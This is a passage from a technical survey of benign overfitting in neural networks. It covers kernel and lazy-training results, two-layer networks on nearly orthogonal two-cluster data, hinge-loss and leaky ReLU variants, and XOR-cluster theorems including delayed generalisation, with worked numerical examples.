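The activation function also matters because, on a sphere, a suitable one can give a wide network almost any kernel, including the Gaussian kernel, for which the formula predicts catastrophic overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no standard kernel whose eigenvalues decay slowly enough for benign overfitting in a fixed dimension, and left finding one as an open problem.

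Their simulations matched ασ² closely when the eigenfunctions were independent Gaussian variables. For real kernels the constant can be wrong. For example, with many points on a line, interpolating with the Laplacian kernel amounts to joining neighbouring points with straight segments. A new input falls at a uniformly random position u between its two neighbours, so the noise adds ((1 − u)² + u²)σ² to the squared error, which averages 2σ²/3. The kernel has α = 2, so the formula correctly predicts tempered overfitting, but the excess it predicts is σ², 1.5 times the actual value.

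In 2024, Tin Sum Cheng and colleagues proved part of the classification for independent features with light tails. Eigenvalues that follow a power law give tempered overfitting, and eigenvalues that decay exponentially give catastrophic overfitting. They also found that independence matters for the tempered guarantee, which again casts doubt on whether results for Gaussian features apply to real kernels. For the Laplacian kernel, Rakhlin and Zhai had already proved in 2019 that overfitting is not benign in any fixed dimension.

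### Wide networks in high dimension

Rigorous results for the actual tangent features exist when d grows. In *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020), Montanari and Zhong study the tangent model of a two-layer network with m neurons. The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, and n grows like a power of d. They prove that the model can fit any labels once the number of parameters, md, exceeds n by a logarithmic factor, so m can be far smaller than n.

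Their second result is that if n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) for a whole number ℓ, the interpolator predicts almost exactly like a ridge regression on polynomials of degree at most ℓ. The ridge penalty comes from the higher-degree parts of the kernel, which add almost nothing to the similarity of two different inputs but add a constant to the similarity of each input with itself. They therefore act like a multiple of the identity in the kernel matrix, as the many weak directions do in linear regression.

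The case ℓ = 1 shows that this can be benign. Suppose the true relation is linear, y = β·x + noise, and n is well below d². A lazy ReLU network that fits every label then predicts like the linear model that minimises

Σ(yᵢ − b·xᵢ)² + d‖b‖².

With d = 500 and n = 5,000, Montanari and Zhong's formulas give a signal error of about 1% of ‖β‖² and a noise error of about 0.09σ². As n/d grows, these shrink like d²/n² and d/n. Both go to zero if n grows faster than d but slower than d², so the overfitting is benign. Linear regression on the raw inputs cannot overfit benignly here because there are more examples than input dimensions. A network with 1,000 neurons would have 500,000 trained weights, enough to fit the noise in 5,000 examples.

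The same theorem also shows that when n is well below d^(ℓ+1), the interpolator learns no part of the true relation above degree ℓ. For example, if the relation is quadratic and n is well below d², the excess risk stays positive even without noise.

*Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a classification guarantee for deep networks. Each input is +μ or −μ, depending on its true class, plus a random vector with independent coordinates. An adversary may choose which labels to flip, up to a share η of them. The guarantee assumes that the inputs have bounded length and that the NTK is larger on average, by an amount G, for two inputs from the same class than for two from different classes. Zhu and colleagues found that the NTK assumption usually held on 1,000 images of each MNIST digit.

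They train a ReLU network of any fixed depth with the logistic loss, taking one step of size s per example. Its error against noisy labels is then at most

η + exp(−c (n s (1 − 2η) G / Λ)²),

where c depends on the data distribution and Λ is the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change with the input. If the second term vanishes, the error reaches the best achievable. The bound is weaker for steeper networks, and fitting opposite labels at nearby inputs requires steepness.

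The theorem bounds only the test error after a single pass over the data. Zhu and colleagues argue separately that training can make the loss arbitrarily small if the width is a large enough power of n. Benign overfitting requires both properties in the same network. Zhu and colleagues describe their regression result as benign too, but its bound on excess risk levels off at a constant that depends on the label noise and the random initial weights, so the result does not establish benign overfitting as defined here.

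### Initial weights that make room for the noise

The prediction of tempered overfitting in a fixed dimension applies to networks with standard initial weights. Park and colleagues change these weights to avoid tempered overfitting. They call overfitting "almost benign" if the training error and the excess risk both become arbitrarily small, even if the training error never reaches zero. In regression, this is only slightly weaker than requiring zero training error, because a predictor with training error far below σ² has already fitted nearly all the noise. The definition still excludes ordinary ridge regression with a penalty chosen for good prediction, which leaves a training error near σ².

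Their two-layer ReLU network mixes two kinds of neuron. Some start with ordinary Gaussian weights and respond to a large part of the input space. The others start with thresholds so high that each responds only on a small spherical cap around a random centre. The caps shrink as n grows, until no cap contains more than one training input. The network has to be wide enough for every training input to fall inside some of the caps.

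The kernel matrix is then close to pG + νI, where G comes from the ordinary neurons, p is their share, and νI comes from the local ones. The ordinary neurons therefore perform ridge regression, and the local neurons fit the remaining error at each training input. A new input rarely falls in a cap near a training input, so the local neurons hardly affect its prediction.

For inputs uniform on a sphere of fixed dimension and any bounded labels, Park and colleagues prove that training error and excess risk tend to zero and stay small at all sufficiently late training times. They also prove that, with probability tending to one, the weights converge to a limit that interpolates exactly and whose excess risk vanishes. Trained ReLU networks can therefore overfit in a fully benign way even when the dimension is fixed. But the separation of prediction from memory comes from the initial weights, much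 as Nikolaou separates them by hand with a table, so the result does not explain how networks with standard initial weights behave.

### Which interpolator a linear network selects

A two-layer linear network computes f(x) = a·(Wx), where W is an m × d matrix. The result is the linear function θ·x with θ = Wᵀa, but training adjusts a and W separately. Under gradient flow,

dθ/dt = −(‖a‖² I + WᵀW) g,

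where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. With the squared loss, g is a combination of training inputs. In ordinary linear regression the bracket is just the identity, which keeps a model that starts from zero in the span of those inputs. Here the term WᵀW can push θ out of the span, so training may not select the minimum-norm interpolator.

Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2022), in *The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analyse networks with balanced initial weights, meaning that aaᵀ = WWᵀ. Earlier research had shown that if training fits the data from such a start, it ends at the interpolator that minimises

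‖θ‖^(3/2) − θ(0)·θ/√‖θ(0)‖.

If θ(0) is close to zero, the second term is negligible and the solution is close to the minimum-norm interpolator. Otherwise, the part of the solution outside the span of the training inputs is

θ⊥ = (2/3) √‖θ‖ · θ(0)⊥/√‖θ(0)‖,

a rescaled copy of the initial guess. Inside the span nothing changes, because the equations θ·xᵢ = yᵢ fix that part completely.

Chatterji and colleagues show that the scaling factor is predictable, because ‖θ‖ is close to σ√(n/Tₖ), the length needed to fit the noise. If ψ is the rescaled guess, ‖θ∗ − ψ‖² replaces ‖θ∗‖² in the bound on the signal error, because a good guess supplies the part of the signal that the training inputs miss. In the worked example from linear regression, with σ = 1 and a signal of length one, starting at about 0.7θ∗ would make ψ equal θ∗. The noise part of the bound is the same as for the minimum-norm interpolator.

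Such a guess requires knowing the answer roughly in advance. Chatterji and colleagues prove that when the initial weights are random, with θ(0) and −θ(0) equally likely, the expected excess risk is at least that of the minimum-norm interpolator.

*Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (Chatterji and Long, 2022) extends the analysis to any number of layers. Chatterji and Long had no exact description of the interpolator that training selects, but their analysis works without one because, at any depth, the solution is the minimum-norm interpolator plus a part θ⊥ outside the span of the training inputs. This part adds at most a constant times (Tₖ/n)‖θ⊥‖² to the bound on excess risk.

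The first layer controls the size of θ⊥. Each gradient step adds only combinations of training inputs to this layer, so training doesn't change its component outside their span. If the first layer starts at zero, θ⊥ stays zero and the network has exactly the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator. Chatterji and Long prove that training reaches interpolation if the layers are wide enough, the middle layers start as identity matrices and the last layer starts with large enough random weights. The network then overfits benignly if the conditions from linear regression hold and the first layer starts small enough.

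Adding layers did not reduce the error from fitting noise, and the bound on the additional error grows with the number of layers. In simulations of three-layer linear networks with 100 examples, larger initial weights in either the first or the last layer increased the excess risk. In three-layer ReLU networks trained on 500 noisy examples, larger initial weights in the first layer still increased the risk, but larger ones in the last layer had no significant effect. The linear analysis therefore applies only partly to networks with activations.

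### Features that never adapt

A lazy network keeps the features set by its random initial weights. Montanari and Zhong illustrate the drawback with 20-dimensional inputs and a signal that depends on only one direction, β·x. A fifth of the signal's variance comes from a polynomial of degree four in β·x. By their theorem, a lazy network misses this part until n reaches about 20⁴, or 160,000 examples, because it has to fit the signal as a general polynomial in all 20 inputs. A network that could turn its neurons towards β would only have to find one direction and then fit a curve in one variable. The two-layer networks of Montanari and Urbani find such a direction early in training.

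Critics of the lazy approach object that the neurons hardly move, so the network learns no meaningful features. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2024) accepts the objection but notes that training outside the lazy regime remains extremely hard to analyse. It describes the evidence outside that regime as empirical or fragmentary for general regression problems. The proofs that go beyond lazy training concern classification.

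## Two-layer networks on nearly orthogonal data

Neural networks can overfit benignly even when training moves their weights far from their starting values. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023) proved this in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* for two-layer networks of any width, on data with so many dimensions that any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. Training can then fit each label, right or wrong, almost independently of the others. The trained network also classifies much as a linear model would, which limits what we can conclude from the result about networks in general.

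### Two clusters with flipped labels

The inputs have the form

x = ỹμ + z,

where the true label ỹ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, μ is a fixed vector and z is noise. The d coordinates of z are independent, with mean zero, variance about 1 and light tails. The inputs therefore form two clouds, centred at +μ and −μ. For a share η of the examples, the recorded label y is the opposite of ỹ.

If z is Gaussian with equal variances, the best classifier takes the sign of μ·x, and its clean test error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds ‖μ‖. When ‖μ‖² = 50, this error is below one in a trillion. The hard part is estimating μ from n examples when d is much larger than n.

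An input has a squared length of about d. The inner product of two different inputs is the sum of a signal term of about ‖μ‖² or −‖μ‖² and a random noise term of size about √d. The data are nearly orthogonal if the sizes of n such inner products add up to much less than d, so d has to be well above both n‖μ‖² and n².

### Averaging the examples

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, explain the mechanism with a very simple classifier, the sign of v·x with

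v = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

A correctly labelled example contributes μ plus noise to this sum, and a mislabelled one contributes −μ plus noise. Altogether,

v ≈ (1 − 2η)nμ + Σ yᵢzᵢ.

The first term predicts new labels, and the second fits the old ones. To see how, take training example k and split yₖ v·xₖ, which is positive if the classifier reproduces the recorded label, into three parts:

- The example's own contribution is ‖xₖ‖², or about d.
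- The signal in the other examples contributes about (1 − 2η)n‖μ‖². This is positive if the label is right and negative if it is wrong.
- The noise in the other examples contributes a random amount of about √(nd).

The classifier therefore fits the wrong labels if d is well above n‖μ‖². A new input did not contribute to v, so only the other two parts remain. The classifier gets it right unless the random part, whose typical size is about √(nd), outweighs the signal, (1 − 2η)n‖μ‖². The signal is about (1 − 2η)√(n‖μ‖⁴/d) times as large as the random part, and the chance that a Gaussian variable exceeds r standard deviations is at most exp(−r²/2). So the clean test error is, up to constants, at most exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/d).

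Suppose n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and ‖μ‖² = 1,000. Ignoring constants, each training example contributes 10⁶ to its own output, in the direction of its given label. If that label is wrong, the signal in the other examples pushes the output the opposite way by 10⁵, and their noise adds or subtracts about 10⁴, so the classifier still fits every wrong label. On a new input, the signal is 10⁵ and the noise is only about 10⁴. The exponent n‖μ‖⁴/d is 100, so errors are extremely rare.

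With ‖μ‖² = 50, the classifier still fits all the training data, but the signal on a new input drops to 5,000, half the size of the noise. The exponent is then 0.25, and a bound of the form 2exp(−0.25) exceeds 1, so it gives no information about the error. At η = 0.1, this classifier misclassifies roughly a third of new Gaussian inputs, while the best classifier almost never errs.

So the signal must be strong enough to show up in the average but too weak to outweigh an example's own contribution. Roughly, ‖μ‖² must lie between √(d/n) and d/n, which is 100 to 10,000 in this example.

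### What the best linear separator does

Chatterji and Long had already analysed such data in 2021 for the maximum-margin linear classifier, which gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches. They proved that the classifier's error against noisy labels approaches η when ‖μ‖² is well below d/n and the noise has similar variance in all directions.

Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, extended this to stronger signals and to noise with heavier tails. They also proved that the lower limit on the signal is necessary. When d is well above n² and the noise is Gaussian with comparable variances, overfitting is benign if ‖μ‖ is well above (d/n)^(1/4), but not if ‖μ‖ is of that order or smaller.

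The upper limit is different. A maximum-margin classifier can give mislabelled examples extra weight, which a plain average cannot do, so it can fit them even when the signal is strong. For noise of variance 1 in every direction, Hashimoto and colleagues show that the clean test error is governed by

ηn/d + 1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴),

and vanishes when this sum does. The first term doesn't depend on the signal at all. To fit a mislabelled example, the classifier has to cancel the signal's effect on it, and a stronger effect needs a larger correction. At a new input, the ηn corrections together come to about √(ηn/d) of the signal's effect, however strong the signal is. Without label noise this term is absent, and a stronger signal keeps helping.

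These classifiers have no threshold, so their boundaries pass through the origin. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) adds one by appending a constant feature to every input. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, this leaves the condition for benign overfitting unchanged as the data grow.

### The theorem for trained networks

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett train the hidden weights of a two-layer network by gradient descent on the logistic loss, with output weights fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m. The activation is a leaky ReLU with its corner rounded off, so its slope is always between γ and 1. For a large enough constant C, they assume:

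- d ≥ C·max(n‖μ‖², n² log n).
- ‖μ‖² ≥ C log n.
- η ≤ 1/C.
- The steps are small and the initial weights smaller still.

Then, with high probability, training makes the loss as small as we like, so the network fits every label, and its error against noisy labels is at most

η + 2exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

The exponent is the same as in the averaging argument. The result holds for any width m ≥ 1, and whether a label is flipped may depend on the input. When flips are random and the noise is Gaussian, an earlier lower bound cited in the paper implies that no method can improve on this result except in the constants.

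The proof must show that training fits the wrong labels and that these labels don't dominate it. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett prove both by showing that the losses on all examples shrink at about the same rate.

In a gradient step, example i has the weight

gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ f(xᵢ))),

which is close to 1 if the network gets the label badly wrong and close to 0 if it fits the label comfortably. One small step raises yᵢ f(xᵢ) by an amount proportional to

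gᵢ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² + Σ gⱼ yᵢyⱼ ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other examples. Because the activation's slope is never below γ, ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² is at least of order γ²d. The inner products of different gradients are no larger than those of the inputs, up to constants. So the gradients are nearly orthogonal too, at every point in training. The features may change as much as they like, as long as those of different examples never line up.

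As long as the weights gᵢ are comparable, the first term dominates, and each example's progress depends mainly on its own weight. An example that falls behind has a larger gᵢ, so it progresses faster until it catches up. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett prove by induction that the ratio of any two weights stays below a constant multiple of 1/γ² throughout training.

It follows that a small share of wrong labels can't outweigh the correct ones, so each step moves the network in the direction that helps new, correctly labelled inputs. This is why η has to be below some constant. The bound also means that training can't stop before it has fitted every example, because the length of the loss gradient is always at least γ‖μ‖/4 times the average of the gᵢ. The number of steps needed to bring the loss down to ε grows like 1/ε².

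The condition on d is restrictive. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072. Even with C = 1, the requirement d ≥ n² log n limits the training set to about 30 photographs, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

### Where training ends

The KKT theorem for homogeneous networks does not apply to this network because its activation is rounded. Frei, Vardi and colleagues use the ordinary leaky ReLU, which the theorem covers, and characterise every possible end point of training. On nearly orthogonal data, every KKT point has the same decision boundary as a linear classifier Σ sᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the weights sᵢ are positive and differ by at most a factor of about 1/γ². Gradient flow converges in direction to such a point from any initial weights.

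The KKT conditions show why a nonlinear network ends up with a straight boundary. They say that a neuron with a positive output weight has the weight vector

wⱼ = (1/√m) Σ cᵢ yᵢ φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

Take its inner product with training input xₖ. The k-th term dominates, because xₖ is nearly perpendicular to all the other inputs, and so wⱼ·xₖ has the sign of yₖ. This determines the slope φ′ on every example: it is 1 if the label is +1 and γ if it is −1. All neurons with positive output weights therefore have the same weight vector, v. By the same reasoning, all those with negative output weights share another one, u. With half the neurons of each kind,

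f(x) = (√m/2)(φ(v·x) − φ(u·x)).

Even a network with a thousand neurons computes the same function as one with two, whose weight vectors are u and v. Since φ is strictly increasing, f(x) is positive exactly when v·x > u·x. The boundary is the flat surface (v − u)·x = 0, where v − u is a positive multiple of Σ cᵢyᵢxᵢ.

The coefficients cᵢ are similar in size because an example can reach its required margin only through its own term. The classifier is therefore close to the plain average, and the earlier calculation applies. Frei, Vardi and colleagues state their theorem for several clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular, and note that the proof needs only a small change to cover two opposite clusters. They also cover Gaussian inputs with one strong coordinate that determines the label, much like the worked example for linear regression. If that coordinate has variance d^ρ, with ρ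 between 1/2 and 1, and the others have variance 1, overfitting is benign once d exceeds about n^(1/(1−ρ)).

The theorem requires a noise rate of η ≤ 0.49γ², which is about 12% for γ = 0.5 and only 0.5% for γ = 0.1. This limit is probably due more to the proof than to the network. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular and equally long, the KKT conditions give every example the same coefficient, 2/((1 + γ²)‖x‖²), whatever γ is. Equal coefficients amount to a plain average, which tolerates flip rates close to one half.

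The KKT theorem describes the limit of infinite training and assumes random label flips. The theorem of Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett holds after a finite number of steps and allows label flips that depend on the input, but only up to an unspecified rate.

### Is this more than a linear classifier?

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett acknowledge that the best classifier for their data is linear, but they describe the model and its training as "fundamentally nonlinear". They prove that the first gradient step changes the weights by at least γ‖μ‖/C times their initial length. The weights then grow without limit, and neither behavior is possible in the lazy regime. This is a reply to the objection that a network with a linear boundary, on such data, only repeats what Chatterji and Long proved for linear classifiers.

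The first-step result is weaker evidence that the network learns its features than it looks, since it depends on choosing tiny initial weights. The KKT analysis is more convincing because it shows that neurons that start in random directions all turn towards one of two vectors determined by the data.

But the features the network learns don't let it do anything a linear model couldn't. On nearly orthogonal inputs, even the lazy network's kernel is close to a multiple of x·z, so lazy training would give much the same boundary. These data therefore cannot show whether leaving the lazy regime makes overfitting more or less harmful. The theorems do show that benign overfitting can occur even when features change during training and the loss is non-convex. Both papers name nonlinear boundaries as the next problem, and later researchers studied them using XOR data.

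### Neurons that can switch off

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett assume a smooth activation whose slope never falls below γ. Xu and Gu (2023), in *Benign overfitting of non-smooth neural networks beyond lazy training*, call this setting "semi-linear" because such an activation shares several properties with a linear function. They require neither smoothness nor a lower bound on the slope, so their analysis covers the ordinary ReLU.

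A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every training input stops learning, which practitioners call the dying ReLU problem. If this happened to all the neurons that could fit a particular wrong label, the network would never fit that label. Xu and Gu show that if the width is at least a constant times log n, then for each example, a fixed share of the neurons are initially active and have an output weight of the right sign. The proof must then show that enough of these neurons stay active during training.

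This lets them obtain the same exponent, n‖μ‖⁴/d up to constants, though the signal must be stronger by a logarithmic factor. They also drop the assumption that the noise coordinates are independent, and their bound on training time grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

### Hinge loss and labels the network refuses to fit

Losses stay balanced under the logistic loss, but not necessarily under the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). The hinge loss is zero once an example's margin reaches 1, and the example then has no influence on training. The ratio between two examples' weights in the gradient can therefore be infinite, and the KKT theorem doesn't apply either. In *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, George, Murray and colleagues (2023) instead count how often clean and mislabelled examples update each neuron.

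Their inputs have length one. A share s of the squared length is signal and the rest is noise perpendicular to the signal, so a perfect classifier exists for every s above zero. In the earlier notation, ‖μ‖² is about sd when s is small. The table gives their three results, ignoring constants, and applies them to the example with n = 100 and d = 1,000,000, assuming k = 10 of the labels are wrong.

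| Signal share s | ‖μ‖² in the example | Fits the wrong labels? | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/√(nd) | Below 100 | Yes | At least 1/8 |
| √(log n/d) to 1/n | 2,000 to 10,000 | Yes | At most exp(−cds²) |
| 1/n to 1/k | 10,000 to 100,000 | No | At most exp(−cds²) |

The first boundary agrees with the averaging argument, since n‖μ‖⁴/d equals 1 at s = 1/√(nd). The hinge-loss theorems do not cover the range between 100 and 2,000, although the logistic-loss results cover much of it. The hinge-loss error bound is also weaker than the one for the logistic loss, where the exponent would be of order nds².

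In the last row the network doesn't interpolate. To fit an input from the positive cluster that is mislabelled −1, it needs a neuron with a negative output weight that is active on that input. But correctly labelled negative examples turn those neurons towards −μ, and when the signal is strong this makes them inactive on the whole positive cluster. Meanwhile, the mislabelled example lowers the activations of the neurons with positive output weights until they are inactive on it too. With no active neurons, the network's output on this example is exactly zero, the gradient vanishes and the loss stays at 1. In the benign range, the proof shows that every mislabelled example keeps at least one neuron that can fit it.

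This failure to fit depends on the activation. A leaky ReLU always passes on some gradient, and a leaky ReLU network trained with hinge loss and small enough steps and initial weights fits every training set that a linear classifier can separate. Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, using an argument similar to the convergence proof for the perceptron, an early learning rule for linear classifiers. When the signal is strong, an ordinary ReLU network fails to fit wrong labels that a leaky one would fit, but both can still predict well.

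### Fewer dimensions

Karhadkar and colleagues also reduce the required dimension d from order n² log n to order n. They require only that no combination of the noise vectors nearly cancels out, rather than that the vectors be nearly perpendicular. This condition holds with high probability once d exceeds a constant times n.

Their proof compares the lengths of weight vectors. They show that the length of the trained network's weights is at most a constant times 1/(γ√m) times that of the maximum-margin linear classifier. For inputs of length one, a linear classifier that fitted all n labels using only the noise would need weights of length about √n. A classifier that uses the signal, and corrects only the k wrong labels, needs weights of length about √(1/s + k). With n = 1,000, k = 10 and s = 0.1, these lengths are about 32 and 4.5. A network whose weights are nearly as short as possible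 must therefore use the signal.

For this they need k to be at most a small multiple of γ²n, and s to be at least a constant times 1/k. That is a much stronger signal than in the results for nearly orthogonal data. The clean test error is then at most

exp(−Cγ²d/k),

and they prove a lower bound of the form exp(−C′d/(γk)), so the dependence on d/k is right. This matches the linear result of Hashimoto and colleagues, where label noise contributes a term ηn/d = k/d that no amount of signal can remove.

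The lower bound means that if d grows only in proportion to n while the flip rate stays fixed, the clean test error stays above a positive constant. That constant may be tiny, but strictly speaking the overfitting is tempered. For benign overfitting, d still has to grow faster than the number of wrong labels, although it no longer has to grow like n². If s is below a constant times γ³/d, the network fits all the training data but misclassifies at least an eighth of new inputs.

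The argument also needs a linear classifier that fits the flipped labels. With a fixed flip rate, no such classifier exists when n is far larger than d, even if the network has more than enough parameters to fit those labels. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett asked when a network with more weights than examples, but fewer input dimensions than examples, can overfit benignly. Results by Montanari and Zhong and by Park and colleagues show that such networks can do so under lazy training in some regression problems, but none of the proofs for these two-cluster data covers this case.

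## Two-layer networks that learn a nonlinear boundary

The theorems on two clusters do not show whether a network can fit noisy labels and still learn a nonlinear boundary. In October 2023, two papers proved that it can when the data form four clusters in an exclusive-or (XOR) pattern. Both proofs still require far more input dimensions than training examples.

### Four clusters

In a two-dimensional example of XOR data, the clusters at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) have true label +1 and those at (0, 3) and (0, −3) have true label −1, so opposite clusters share a label. The name XOR fits because the label is −1 exactly when x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have different signs.

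A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin gives opposite answers at x and −x. Here those two inputs are equally likely and have the same true label, so one answer is always wrong and the clean test error is 50%, whatever the direction of the boundary. Adding a threshold helps only partly: a line can cut one cluster off from the other three and so get three of the four right, but never all four. Four ReLU neurons are enough to classify by the sign of

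|x₁| − |x₂| = φ(x₁) + φ(−x₁) − φ(x₂) − φ(−x₂).

In the high-dimensional version, the centres are ±μ₁ and ±μ₂, with μ₁ and μ₂ perpendicular and of equal length ‖μ‖. Each input is a centre plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each of the d coordinates, so only two of the d directions are informative about the label. Noise then flips a fraction η of the labels.

In *Random Feature Amplification*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) had already studied such clusters with a very strong signal, where ‖μ‖² is at least a large constant times d in these units. They proved that one large gradient step turns most neurons noticeably towards a cluster centre. After a fixed number of further steps, the network assigns every training example its true class, including the mislabelled ones, so it has learned the XOR boundary without interpolating. In experiments with 15% of the labels flipped,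 they kept training until the network fitted the flipped labels too. This lowered test accuracy when n was much larger than d, but when d was much larger than n, test accuracy against noisy labels stayed at 85%, the best achievable.

### After one step

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, turned the second observation into a theorem, though for a much weaker signal. They train a two-layer network in the same way as in the two-cluster theorem, but with the ordinary ReLU. For a large constant C, they assume:

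- ‖μ‖² ≥ C n^0.51 √d.
- d ≥ C n²‖μ‖².
- η ≤ 1/C.
- m ≥ C n^0.02.
- The step size is at most 1/(Cnd), and the initial weights are tiny compared with the first step.

With high probability, the network then fits every training label at every step from 1 to √n. After the first step, its clean test error is close to 1/2. From about step Cn^0.01 to step √n, the clean test error is at most exp(−c n^0.99 ‖μ‖⁴/d) for some constant c. Under the first condition, this bound is smaller than exp(−c n^2.01).

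The first step can be worked out almost by hand. The network's initial outputs are close to zero, so all examples have the same weight in the gradient, and neuron j ends up with a weight vector close to a positive multiple of

aⱼ Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where the sum runs over the examples that happened to activate the neuron at the start, about half of them. Since φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, the neurons with positive and negative output weights combine into a linear function. In a wide network, the random halves average out, and the output is roughly a multiple of (Σ yᵢxᵢ)·x with the sum over all n examples.

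This is the plain average that explained the two-cluster results, and it fits every label here for the same reason. It fails on new inputs, as any linear function must. The average also contains almost no signal, because examples from +μ₁ and −μ₁ have the same label and their centres cancel, except for chance differences in how many examples each cluster has.

### How the neurons find the clusters

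At the start, a neuron with a positive output weight is active on about half of each cluster, but by chance the numbers differ by something like √n. If it is active on more examples from +μ₁ than from −μ₁, the first step moves its weight vector slightly towards +μ₁.

That slight movement changes which examples activate the neuron. The lead of √n examples contributes about √n‖μ‖² to the neuron's response to another example from +μ₁, while the noise in all n examples contributes at most about n√d. The first term is larger because ‖μ‖² ≥ C n^0.51 √d. So all the correctly labelled examples from +μ₁ now activate the neuron, but no new ones from −μ₁ do. At the next step the lead is of order n instead of √n, and from then on the neuron moves steadily towards +μ₁.

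If a neuron has a negative output weight, correctly labelled examples from +μ₁ push it away from +μ₁ and so towards −μ₁. It then responds to examples from −μ₁, which push it back. Its component along μ₁ therefore stays at about the size of one step, or grows far more slowly than that of the positive neurons, which grows in proportion to the number of steps. The positive neurons soon dominate the output on new inputs from ±μ₁ and, by the same reasoning, the negative neurons dominate on ±μ₂. The predictions start to resemble those of the four-neuron classifier, while each training example's own term keeps the network fitting that example's label.

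Researchers use the terms grokking and delayed generalisation for this pattern, in which test performance rises from chance to near perfect well after the network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), on small, algorithmically generated datasets. The delay in the XOR theorem is short by comparison, since n^0.01 is below 1.3 even for ten billion examples. In experiments by Xu and colleagues with n = 200, d = 40,000 and 5% of the labels flipped, the boundary was close to linear after one step and had the XOR shape by step 15. The delay was longer in *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), where a network with 2,048 hidden neurons and standard initial weights fitted such data by the fifth epoch but began to generalise only around the eightieth. The paper also proves that, for an XOR task, starting from input features learned by a smaller network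 can remove the delay.

A delay between fitting the training data and generalizing is not, by itself, evidence that a model has learned something nonlinear. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that this delay, known as grokking, also occurs in linear ridge regression trained by gradient descent with weight decay. The delay also doesn't always occur on XOR clusters. When the signal is as strong as in the 2022 paper, the network learns the clusters before it fits the wrong labels.

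### What the theorem leaves out

Together, the two conditions on ‖μ‖² require d to be at least of order n^5.02. For 100 examples, that is about ten billion dimensions, even with C = 1. The experiments used far fewer dimensions than the theorem requires, so the true requirement is probably much milder.

The limit of √n steps matters more. The proof requires the gradient weights of all examples to stay nearly equal, whereas for two clusters their ratio only had to stay bounded. The weights stay nearly equal only because the network has barely begun to reduce its loss. With a step size of at most 1/(Cnd), one step changes an example's output by at most about 1/(2Cn²). After √n steps with n = 100, the outputs are below about 0.0005 in size, and the loss is still almost log 2, its starting value. Each output has the same sign as its label, so the network interpolates in the sense used for classification.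 Xu and colleagues leave open what happens when training continues until the loss is small.

### A convolutional network trained to small loss

*Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) studies a different version of the problem, in which training does reach small loss. Each input consists of two patches of d numbers. One patch holds the signal, which is ±u for class +1 and ±v for class −1. The vectors u and v both have length ‖μ‖. The other patch holds only Gaussian noise, here taken to have variance 1. The network applies the same filters to both patches and adds the results. For the same reason as before, no linear function of the whole input through the origin can do better than random guessing.

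Meng and colleagues assume that d exceeds both n² and n‖μ‖² by logarithmic factors, that η is below a constant, and that the initial weights and steps are small. The width only has to grow like log n. Training then brings the loss below any chosen level, and at that point:

- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁d, the error against noisy labels is at most η + exp(−C₂n‖μ‖⁴/d).
- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃d, it is at least η + C₄, where C₄ is a positive constant.

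Overfitting therefore becomes harmful once ‖μ‖² falls below the order of √(d/n). This is the same threshold as for linear classifiers on two clusters, so in this model the XOR pattern changes the threshold by at most a constant factor. In the earlier example with n = 100 and d = 1,000,000, the benign range for ‖μ‖² is again roughly 100 to 10,000. The conditions for the fully connected network cannot be met at these values, because they require ‖μ‖² to be both above 10,000 and below 100.

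Much of this difference comes from the architecture. The network applies each filter to the signal patch separately, so whether the filter responds there depends only on which of the four signals the patch contains. A filter that responds to +u does so in every example that contains +u and never responds to −u, so its lead is of order n from the first step. In the fully connected network, noise initially determines which examples activate a neuron, so the lead has to grow from order √n.

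The first theorem also requires the cosine of the angle between u and v to be below 1/2, because the proof only shows that two examples' gradient weights differ by a factor of at most about 2. A second theorem allows u and v to be almost parallel, but it needs d to be at least of order n³m³‖μ‖², up to logarithms. It also leaves a gap between the signal strengths for which it proves overfitting benign and those for which it proves overfitting harmful. In simulations with a cosine of 0.8, d = 200 and 10% of the labels flipped, the transition between low and high test accuracy still followed a line of constant n‖μ‖⁴/d, as the first theorem would predict.

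Neither paper's result implies the other's:

| | Xu and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and noise | Added together | In separate patches |
| Signal strength ‖μ‖², ignoring constants and logarithms | n^0.51 √d to d/n² | √(d/n) to d/n |
| Training loss at the end | Close to log 2 | As small as desired |
| Near-chance stage early in training | Proved | Not treated |
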